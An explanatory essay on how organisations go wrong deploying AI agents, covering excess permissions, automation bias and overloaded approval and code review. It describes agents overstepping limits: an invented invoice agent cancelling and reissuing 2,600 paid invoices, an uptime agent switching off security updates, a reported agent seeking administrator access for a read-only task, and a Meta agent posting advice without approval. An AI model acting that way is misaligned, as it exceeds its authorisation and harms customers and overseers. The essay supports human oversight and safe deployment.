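# How organisations go wrong when they deploy AI agents: over-trust, excess permissions and skipped reviews

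## How an agent gets its instructions, access and approval inside an organisation

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions with text, an agent runs commands, changes files, queries databases or sends messages, then reads the result and takes another step, often many times in a row. Companies, public bodies and AI laboratories now give agents work that employees used to do. To do this, they have to give the agent instructions and access to their systems, and decide who, if anyone, approves its actions.

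Much of the harm from AI agents starts with ordinary decisions by staff. People act on an agent's wrong answers, give it more access than the job requires, use a trial version for real work before anyone has checked its security, or word an instruction so that the agent does something they didn't intend. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access.

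### An invented example: the invoice agent

Suppose a company sends ten thousand invoices a month, and about forty fail each week because a tax number is missing or a purchase order does not match. An analyst on the billing team spends most of every Monday fixing them, and decides to build an agent to do it.

She starts with a prototype, a trial version that only has to show that the idea works. She builds it on a test system, a copy of the billing software filled with made-up customers. A wrong edit there can't affect production, the live system that real customers and their money depend on. By the end of the afternoon the agent repairs 19 of the 20 faults she planted, and she shows her manager. So far she has made every decision alone, and her only evidence is a success rate on cases she thought of herself, which did not include the invoice that a customer is disputing in court. The Australian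 Cyber Security Centre and its partners also point out that an agent may act differently on two runs of the same prompt, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding data shifts. A clean test run is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary program.

To access production systems, the agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system. A token is a string of characters that software sends with each request, where a person would log in. The system then checks who is asking (authentication) and whether that party may do this particular thing (authorisation). Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. Companies commonly manage authorisation through roles, which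 are named bundles of permissions. For example, a "billing clerk" can read and correct invoices, while a "billing administrator" can also cancel them, issue refunds and export the customer list.

The man who runs the billing system decides which role to give the agent, based only on a one-line request from the analyst. The agent needs to read failed invoices and edit three fields, but no existing role allows exactly that. Building one would take him an afternoon, so he assigns the administrator role, which takes a minute.

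He has broken the rule of least privilege, one of eight principles for designing protection into computers that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this rule, every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reprinted for a university course in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). Their main reason was to limit the damage from "an accident or error", rather than from attackers.

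Saltzer and Schroeder also saw why mistakes of this kind last. They were writing about flaws in protection software, but their reasoning also applies to a badly chosen role. People with too little access complain quickly because they can't work, but excess access goes unnoticed because normal use doesn't involve attempting actions that should be blocked. The analyst sees that the agent works, but nobody sees its blast radius, meaning everything that one mistaken action could damage given the access it holds.

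She could have avoided the request by pasting in her own token, but the logs would then have recorded the agent's edits under her name. Nobody could have told afterwards whether she or the agent had cancelled an invoice.

A developer usually gives an agent standing instructions in a system prompt, which accompanies every use, and a user then adds a specific task. The analyst's system prompt tells the agent to resolve all failed invoices and keep working until the queue is empty. To her, this can only mean repairing them. But cancelling a failed invoice also removes it from the queue, and the agent's role permits cancelling. Engineers call this kind of shortcut specification gaming. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan,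 2025) lists both an unclear task and more tools than the task needs among the conditions that can set off an incident.

The company has a rule that would have helped: new software that handles customer data must pass a security review, in which a specialist checks what the system can reach, how it treats data and where it is weak. But the wait is three weeks, month-end is close, and the agent has already been running "on trial" in production for several days without trouble, so the billing manager decides to book the review later. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) describes the pressure she is under. Effort spent on output, such as electricity or ferry crossings, brings fairly certain results and quick, pleasant feedback. Effort spent on safety, at best, prevents an accident, which nobody can observe. After enough uneventful weeks,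 the missing review will stop looking like a breach, a process known as normalisation of deviance. The reviewer would have read the agent's role and system prompt side by side, which nobody else in this example does.

### Approval in daily use

A clerk starts the agent each Monday. Before changing anything, the agent stops and displays an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow the next action. She sees one proposed change at a time, but not the agent's role or system prompt. After forty harmless requests she clicks faster, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

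The alternative is an auto-run mode, in which the agent acts without asking each time. These modes differ in what replaces the person. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several settings for Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model checks actions in the person's place and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Bypass mode drops nearly all checks. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, so at many firms Anthropic has made this choice before any employee thinks about it, although an administrator can reverse it. Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves when it announced the new default in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

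The last person in the chain never works with the agent directly. Someone in finance receives its weekly summary, "41 invoices resolved", and enters the revenue. If he relies on the summary even when it doesn't match the bank statement, psychologists would call this automation bias.

### Why several lapses usually have to coincide

One Monday a faulty file from the bank marks 2,600 paid invoices as failed. The agent cannot repair them because nothing is wrong with them, so it cancels each one and issues a new one. The clerk approves the first few as usual, then picks the option to stop being asked. By lunchtime 2,600 customers have been billed again for something they have already paid for.

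James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied industrial disasters, gave investigators a reason to look beyond whether the clerk was careless. He distinguished active failures, which are errors and violations by people at the controls that do immediate damage, from latent failures, which are decisions whose bad effects don't appear until a local event triggers them. Designers and managers, who work away from the controls, cause most latent failures. In *Human error* (Reason, 2000), he preferred the term "latent conditions" and noted that the decisions behind them need not have been mistakes.

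The clerk's click was the active error. The administrator role, the wording of the system prompt and the postponed review were latent conditions, and the bank's file was the trigger. Without any one of these, the outcome would have been different. With a role limited to three fields, the agent could not have cancelled anything, and someone would have investigated the clogged queue. An instruction to leave alone any invoice without an identifiable fault would have had the same effect. Had the review taken place, the reviewer might have capped the number of cancellations per run. The clerk might have wondered why the queue was 65 times its usual length. Reason described the causes of such accidents as "each one necessary but singly insufficient", and later compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving, with harm getting through when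 the holes line up.

Reason's evidence came from an American nuclear power institute, which had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. At least 92% were man-made, but only about 8% began with the operators; most of the rest came from maintenance or management decisions. Those figures depend on investigators assigning causes after the fact, when it is easy to call an earlier decision a flaw. Reason acknowledged that his idea was "far from being a workable theory" and would fail if people could recognise latent failures only in hindsight. Incident investigators also tend to find chains of events when they start from a chain-of-events model. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* makes the general point that a model's assumptions shape the results of the analysis. The hindsight objection has less force for agents, because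 anyone can read an agent's role or system prompt before an accident.

Reason expected accidents to need fewer lapses in simpler systems, though, because those systems have fewer layers of defence than a nuclear plant. An agent with an administrator's role, in bypass mode, on a system without backups has almost no defences left, so a single misreading can be enough to cause an accident.

Agents also change how directly people are involved in an incident. Ezell and colleagues, who adapted this tradition to AI, place the agent's own error (such as misreading an instruction or overlooking a result) closest to the incident, with the system's design and the circumstances of its use further back. In auto-run mode, there may be nobody operating the agent. Nearly everything that people contribute is then latent, because it comes from choices made days or months earlier by someone who is probably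 busy elsewhere when the damage happens.

### Staff who mean no harm

Security specialists call a person with legitimate access who endangers the organisation an insider threat. Malicious insiders steal, sabotage or commit fraud on purpose. Everyone in the billing story belongs to a second group, which INSA's *Categories of Insider Threats* defines as people who cause harm, or substantially raise the chance of serious harm later, without malicious intent. They may do so by failing to act. The manager met this definition when she postponed the review, weeks before any customer received a second bill.

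In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US cyber security agency CISA divides unintentional threats into negligence, where insiders generally know the policy but choose to ignore it, and accidents, where they make a mistake. The manager is closer to negligence and the clerk to accident. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. According to the overview *Malicious Insider Threats*, better training or procedures may prevent honest mistakes, while more engaged staff may be the answer to negligence. But a company that calls the manager negligent may leave the three-week wait for reviews unchanged, and the next manager will face the same problem at month-end. Reason made this complaint about blame in general, and cited a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless.

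One case doesn't fit neatly into either group. A clerk who isn't allowed to see the discounts that large customers get could ask the invoice agent for them, because its role lets it read them. An agent that uses its access on behalf of someone who lacks that access is called a confused deputy. The clerk's motive may be anything from curiosity to intent to steal.

Official advice on insider threats does not yet fully cover AI agents that have their own access. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, but the new material on AI leaves these agents out. It deals with criminals who use AI to deceive employees, as SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reported.

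### What agents change

Companies gave out overly wide roles long before agents existed, and mostly avoided serious consequences. An ordinary script for failed invoices, running with the same administrator role, would do only what its programmer wrote. It might fill in a wrong tax number 2,600 times, but it would not cancel an invoice unless someone had written code to do so. According to Surapani and colleagues, the main difference is that earlier software worked within a predefined set of actions, whereas an agent turns a goal in plain language into a plan and selects tools as it goes. They cite a count of 177,436 tools published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions. The same agent that corrects a tax number can also write a database query or email a customer, without the analyst having to build either ability.

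Human staff also have broad competence, and companies routinely give a new employee a copy of a colleague's permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *How Security Teams Can Manage Agentic AI Risks* argues that this was tolerable because people understand context and fear consequences, while an agent will exploit every permission it has. That last claim is overstated, because agents sometimes stop and ask, though how often depends partly on settings. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, encourages the model to continue without asking clarifying questions. But agents can seek more access than a task needs. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and sought a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the attempt.

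A clerk cancelling 2,600 invoices by hand would need days and would probably mention it to someone early on. Agents can outpace the people who monitor them, so errors accumulate unnoticed, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn.

These differences make the 1975 account of excess access less reassuring. Surplus permissions used to go unnoticed because people doing the normal work had no reason to try them. An agent that must empty a queue may try whatever its role permits as part of that work.

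## Why staff accept wrong answers from agents

Psychologists studied automation bias in simulated cockpits long before companies had AI agents. They divide it into two kinds of error. A finance employee makes an error of commission when he acts on an agent's wrong summary instead of relying on the bank statement available to him. He makes an error of omission when he misses a problem because he relied on the agent to report it and it didn't.

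### The cockpit experiments

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges for events that required a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

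The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also made six recommendations that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these recommendations on average, and only one student followed none.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that its directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for watching made more errors. Overall, students with the aid got 88.67 of the 100 events right, against 83.68 for students without it.

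Complacency is a related problem, in which people stop monitoring an automated system closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it occurs when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A clerk may therefore overlook a bad invoice because she is answering the phone, even if she has no particular faith in the agent. For this reason, Alberdi (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance", which suggests a cause that may be wrong and so leads companies to remedies, such as training, that don't address every cause.

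### Measuring both kinds of mistake

The term is still useful as a measurement if it describes only what people do. Over-reliance is then the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that a person rejects. Suppose an agent advises on 100 disputed invoices and is right about 90 of them, and four people each review all 100 recommendations.

| Reviewer | Right advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
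| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Checks carefully | 72 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Accepts about three in four at random | 67 | 7 | 70% | 26% |

A manager who looked only at over-reliance would rank the second reviewer first, although that person gets no use out of the agent. Looking only at under-reliance would favour the first reviewer, whose review changes nothing. Software can easily log the overall acceptance rate, but that is also inadequate, because the last two reviewers both accept 74 recommendations, yet one lets through two mistakes and the other seven.

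Calculating either measure requires knowing which advice was wrong. Companies rarely know this at the time, so researchers often plant the errors themselves.

### An AI tool, or an employee named ALEX-3

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers review office documents differently depending on who they think wrote them. The team, from Boston University and the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About a week later, they gave participants 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents that contained errors. Only the stated author varied. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool, others that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had written them, and others that a human employee named Alex had.

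Across the 813 managers in the final analysis, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It mattered only among the 23% of surveyed managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. There, managers checking ALEX-3's work scored about 7 percentage points lower than those checking a tool's, a relative fall of 16%. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged passages that really were errors. Those checking ALEX-3's work were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another review, even though the experiment penalised unnecessary requests. They assigned themselves 9 points less responsibility for the documents and the AI system 8 points more.

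This evidence is weaker than the publicity suggested. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports 18% fewer errors found but doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. Fortune's article on the study, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), also omits this. If the 23% share held among the managers analysed, the subgroup had fewer than 190 people, or about 60 per label. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign managers to companies that put agents on the chart, so some other feature of those companies may be responsible for the effect. They checked company size, industry and managers' own use of AI, and none of these produced the same pattern.

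If the effect is real, people seem to have stopped regarding the check as their own job. It doesn't look like greater trust, because people who trusted ALEX-3 more would be unlikely to ask for more second opinions. Wiles described their attitude as "it's already not my job" in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Skitka's students who off-loaded responsibility to the aid may have been doing the same thing.

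The managers' low scores in the study may matter more to a company that relies on managers to sign off an agent's work. Those who believed a tool had written the drafts scored 0.48 on average, where a perfect reviewer would score 1, and scores were about as low for drafts attributed to the human, Alex. With 20 minutes to review five documents, experienced managers were poor at catching mistakes, whoever had supposedly made them.

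### Doctors given wrong advice

Much of the recent evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where researchers can score an answer against a known diagnosis. In summer 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

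In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who were offered ChatGPT advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group offered error-free advice. Their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, the drop in the other three was about twice as large. It might have been larger still if everyone had consulted ChatGPT, but only about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

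*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) included an unaided baseline and measured both kinds of reliance. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. For each question, they committed to an answer, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. The researchers relied on the system's own errors, which were common enough that they didn't need to plant any.

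Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician was right and the system wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%), which is over-reliance. When the physician was wrong and the system right, the physician failed to adopt its answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%), which is under-reliance. A hospital that tried to fix only over-reliance, say by telling physicians to be more sceptical, could easily make under-reliance worse.

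When the system's answer was right, physicians who judged that at least one source supported it adopted it 77% of the time, compared with 34% for those who saw no support. When the answer was wrong, physicians who saw support for it kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw none. These numbers are small, and some physicians may have judged a source more generously because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, a company that adds citations to its agent's answers shouldn't assume that staff will catch more errors.

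Experts in a pathology experiment abandoned right answers after wrong AI advice more often than the dermatology physicians did. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include all the assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Counted the same way, the dermatology physicians abandoned a right answer 3% of the time. The pathology experts also made 29 helpful changes, fewer than the 38 harmful ones. Time pressure didn't increase the number of harmful changes, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

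### Expertise, warnings and accountability

Experience only partly helps people resist wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. When a later one was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

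Experience may even make errors of omission more likely. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites evidence that more experienced pilots were more prone to them. The two findings could both be right. An expert has the knowledge to reject a wrong claim, but must keep looking to notice what nobody has mentioned, and years with a reliable system may weaken that habit.

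Generic warnings have done little. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, alone or in pairs. Students did not do measurably better when every directive included the word "Verify", when they were told that they must verify, or when they had a partner to help watch the instruments. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission.

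Warnings about particular cases look more promising than general ones. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that the researchers derived from the ratings of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't separate the two cues, but I would be surprised if the general accuracy figure accounted for most of the improvement, given how little general warnings achieved in Skitka's research. However, the traffic light will show green for a wrong answer if the other models make the same mistake, for example because they all read the same faulty document.

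Explanations are no safer than citations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but it can only be a partial remedy. The dermatology physicians had all decided first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the system was wrong.

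Effort and incentives affect whether staff challenge an agent's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. In the BCG experiment, 98% of the control group asked for another review when there was no penalty for asking, but only 45% did when unnecessary requests were penalised. A company that makes staff fill in a form to override an agent should expect fewer overrides, including necessary ones.

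Studies conflict on personal accountability. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments in which a total of 1,370 participants imagined themselves in various service jobs. In the first, they imagined working for a marketing agency and checked AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Some learned that they had to verify all the content, submit it to their manager and justify their decisions. Participants with less accountability for checking were more complacent, and so more likely to approve posts with errors. In a later experiment, complacency led to fewer errors when participants were accountable for the outcome than when they were accountable for following the procedure.

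In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. One explanation is that pilots answer for the flight anyway, so an experimenter can add little accountability. Another is that people behave better when they imagine having a strict manager than when they have one. The pilot study is closer to real work, so I would give it more weight than its number of participants suggests.

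### Meta: advice on an internal forum

In March 2026, a wrong answer from an agent led to a security incident at Meta. The Information broke the story from an internal incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on a company forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, although only the engineer should have seen it, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). An employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to see.

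Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

An approval prompt before posting would have been the first chance to stop this. The engineer would have had to read the answer before colleagues could act on it, but might still have missed the mistake. The next safeguard, a footer labelling the post as automated, was in place, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew an agent had written it. Skitka's students also knew that their aid was fallible, but knowing this didn't help them much.

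The engineer could have tried the change on a test system or asked whoever was responsible for the data. Meta's spokesperson said the engineer could have avoided the incident with "other checks". To make those checks, the engineer would have had to doubt the advice or follow a routine that required them even when the advice seemed right.

A better check would have compared who could read the data before and after the change, and blocked the change if the group had grown. Neither The Verge nor The Decoder reports what the advice was, so it's hard to be certain that this check would have fitted the case. But ordinary software can detect a sudden widening of access to sensitive data equally well whether the bad advice came from an agent or a human colleague.

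### Amazon: advice from an outdated wiki

The same month, Amazon reviewed several recent outages of its retail site and app. The company said that in one of them, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the outages involved AI-written code, and that its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon has since updated its internal guidance.

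Press reports suggest a larger role for AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, before someone deleted the reference. Amazon disputes the coverage, but the wiki incident isn't in doubt.

Unlike in the Meta case, the tool may have read the wiki correctly. An engineer who checked whether the page supported the advice might have found that it did and become more confident, as the dermatology physicians did when a source seemed to back a wrong answer. The engineer would have needed to check whether the page was still true. The date of the last edit would have been a clue, and comparing the page with the live system would have settled it.

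A tool could show that date beside its advice, or ignore pages that nobody has confirmed for a year. Amazon didn't say in its account whether the engineer could see where the advice came from. Even if nobody had noticed the error, the company could have limited the damage by applying the change to a small part of the site first and watching what happened.

### When accepting without checking makes sense

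Staff who accept an agent's answer without checking are often making a reasonable choice. Skitka's students did better with the aid than without it, and the dermatology physicians corrected almost five wrong answers for each right one they abandoned. The physicians would have been better off without help only if abandoning a right answer did about five times as much harm as correcting a wrong one did good. That's possible in medicine but seems unlikely in most office work.

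Checking also takes time. A check is worthwhile when it costs less than the chance of an error, multiplied by the chance of catching it and by the cost of the error. Suppose an agent gives one wrong answer in 100, and a check costs £10 of someone's time and catches 80% of errors. The check is then worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than £1,250, so checking a meeting summary for bad wording would waste money.

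Suppose the same agent recommends a change that could expose customer records, which would cost the company £500,000. By the same calculation, the company should spend up to £4,000 on checking that answer, even though the agent is just as reliable as before. "It's usually right" is therefore a good reason to skip the check on the meeting summary but not on the change affecting customer records. An employee who has one habit for both will make the wrong decision about checking one of them.

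Experience with a mostly reliable agent tends to make staff less careful. An agent that gets one answer in 200 wrong has about a 60% chance of getting the next 100 all right. Someone who checks all 100 will probably find no mistakes, and will reasonably start to wonder whether checking is worthwhile. People also tend to check less carefully as the volume of work rises.

The employee spends the ten minutes on the check, but the company and its customers bear most of the cost of an error, so skipping it can be sensible for the employee and bad for everyone else. Personal accountability could give employees more reason to check, but the pilot study gives little reason to expect much from simply announcing it. Cheaper checks may do more. If the check in the example cost £1 instead of £10, it would be worth doing whenever a mistake would cost more than £125. An automatic comparison of who can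 read a database before and after a change costs almost nothing each time, so it is worth running even when the agent is nearly always right.

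## What happens to approvals and code review as agents produce more

An agent can make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still let more mistakes through, if it produces more work than anyone can check properly. The number that get past a check depends on three things:

errors that slip through = number of changes × error rate × (1 − share caught)

The table applies this to a team of programmers before and after they adopt agents. All the figures are invented.

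| | Changes a month | Error rate | Share caught | Errors that slip through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before agents | 200 | 3% | 70% | 1.8 |
| With agents | 1,000 | 1% | 40% | 6 |
| With agents, if reviewers catch as large a share as before | 1,000 | 1% | 70% | 3 |

The agents make a third as many errors per change, but more than three times as many errors get through review. The team's manager could easily miss this, because the share of changes that are still wrong after review has fallen from 0.9% to 0.6%. Even if reviewers still caught the same share of errors as before, more would get through than at the start. To get back to the original 1.8 missed errors, reviewers would have to catch 82% of them.

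The team is unlikely to have time for that. At 15 minutes each, 200 reviews take 50 hours and 1,000 reviews take 250. If the team still has only 50 hours, it can spend three minutes on each change, skip some reviews or leave some to software. Giving every change 15 minutes would take another 200 hours.

### Approval prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. It had earlier reported 93%. Many users have also stopped the prompts from appearing. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

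Experienced users are more likely to let agents run without any approvals. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Everyone in the sample had signed up within roughly the previous five months, so those with 750 sessions were unusually heavy users and may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start.

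Other users keep the approval prompts but write exceptions so broad that few prompts remain. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let its coding agent, Codex, run any command that begins with "python" without asking. Since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, this exception permits almost everything.

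A careful reviewer might also approve 97% of prompts, so that figure doesn't prove that people approve without reading. An overall approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully someone reviews, as with the four invoice reviewers. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them all, one percentage point less than someone who approves everything unread. Automated reviewers, which don't get tired, approve about as often as people do. OpenAI's approves around 99% of the requests it receives, and Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the one in the code editor Cursor approves about 96%. The comparison is rough because the three products submit different actions for approval.

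Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks this is because experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. But an agent that runs freely gives people more occasions to interrupt it, so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more of the dangerous actions.

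To find out whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor test 1,053 paid testers on coding tasks. Each tester saw one planted prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the planted prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong click had no consequences for them. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures compare different people, and those who had already got through 50 prompts may include more fast clickers. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated alternative. But even if developers with their own database at risk were three times as careful as these testers, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

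Even a careful reader can't judge some approval prompts from their text alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). The paper gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains, so the user would have to open the file to judge it.

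### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

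Monthly pull requests per developer doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5-fold to each developer's own use of AI and can't say how much of the rest came from it. With more people contributing, the company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half of all changes. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

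These percentages understate the shift because the total grew so much. If they cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number that received a written comment rose by about two thirds. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully before approving them, but the records can't show this.

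Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI's work less carefully than other work. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion, after adjusting for size.

### What reverts can and cannot reveal

Programmers can revert, or undo, a change that causes trouble. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while output doubled. That's good evidence against a flood of changes that broke something obvious soon after release.

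It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of damage. Someone has to notice a fault before they can revert it, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Programmers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He et al. looked for this and found that in the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But they couldn't see which files each fix touched, and they call the result only suggestive. The number of reverts can also grow while their share of changes stays steady. In the invented example, reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times.

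Studies of open-source projects give a mixed picture of how closely people review agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents received no review, though many of those projects may review very little of anyone's work. In projects that allowed a comparison, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' changes and 31% of people's. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were commands to an AI tool, such as an instruction to fix a failed test, compared with 2% of comments on people's changes.

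Reviewers may become less thorough as they gain experience with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Pull requests written by people in the same projects became less likely to be approved over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. However, the agents may have improved, in which case fewer comments would make sense. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule this out.

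*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong et al., 2026), however, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on code written by people. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers took more care or that the AI-generated code was worse.

There is less evidence on the defects themselves. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit counted about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written changes as in human-written ones, across 470 open-source pull requests. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it has an interest in that result, and models have improved since its report in December 2025. Even so, the result conflicts with the invented example's assumption that agents err less often than people. If the error rate in that example had stayed at 3%, 18 errors would have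 slipped through instead of 6.

Poor code can also work for now, and nobody reverts a change just because it duplicates an existing function. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites January 2026 research that found agents' code contained more redundancy and created more future maintenance work per change than people's code did, yet reviewers felt better about approving it.

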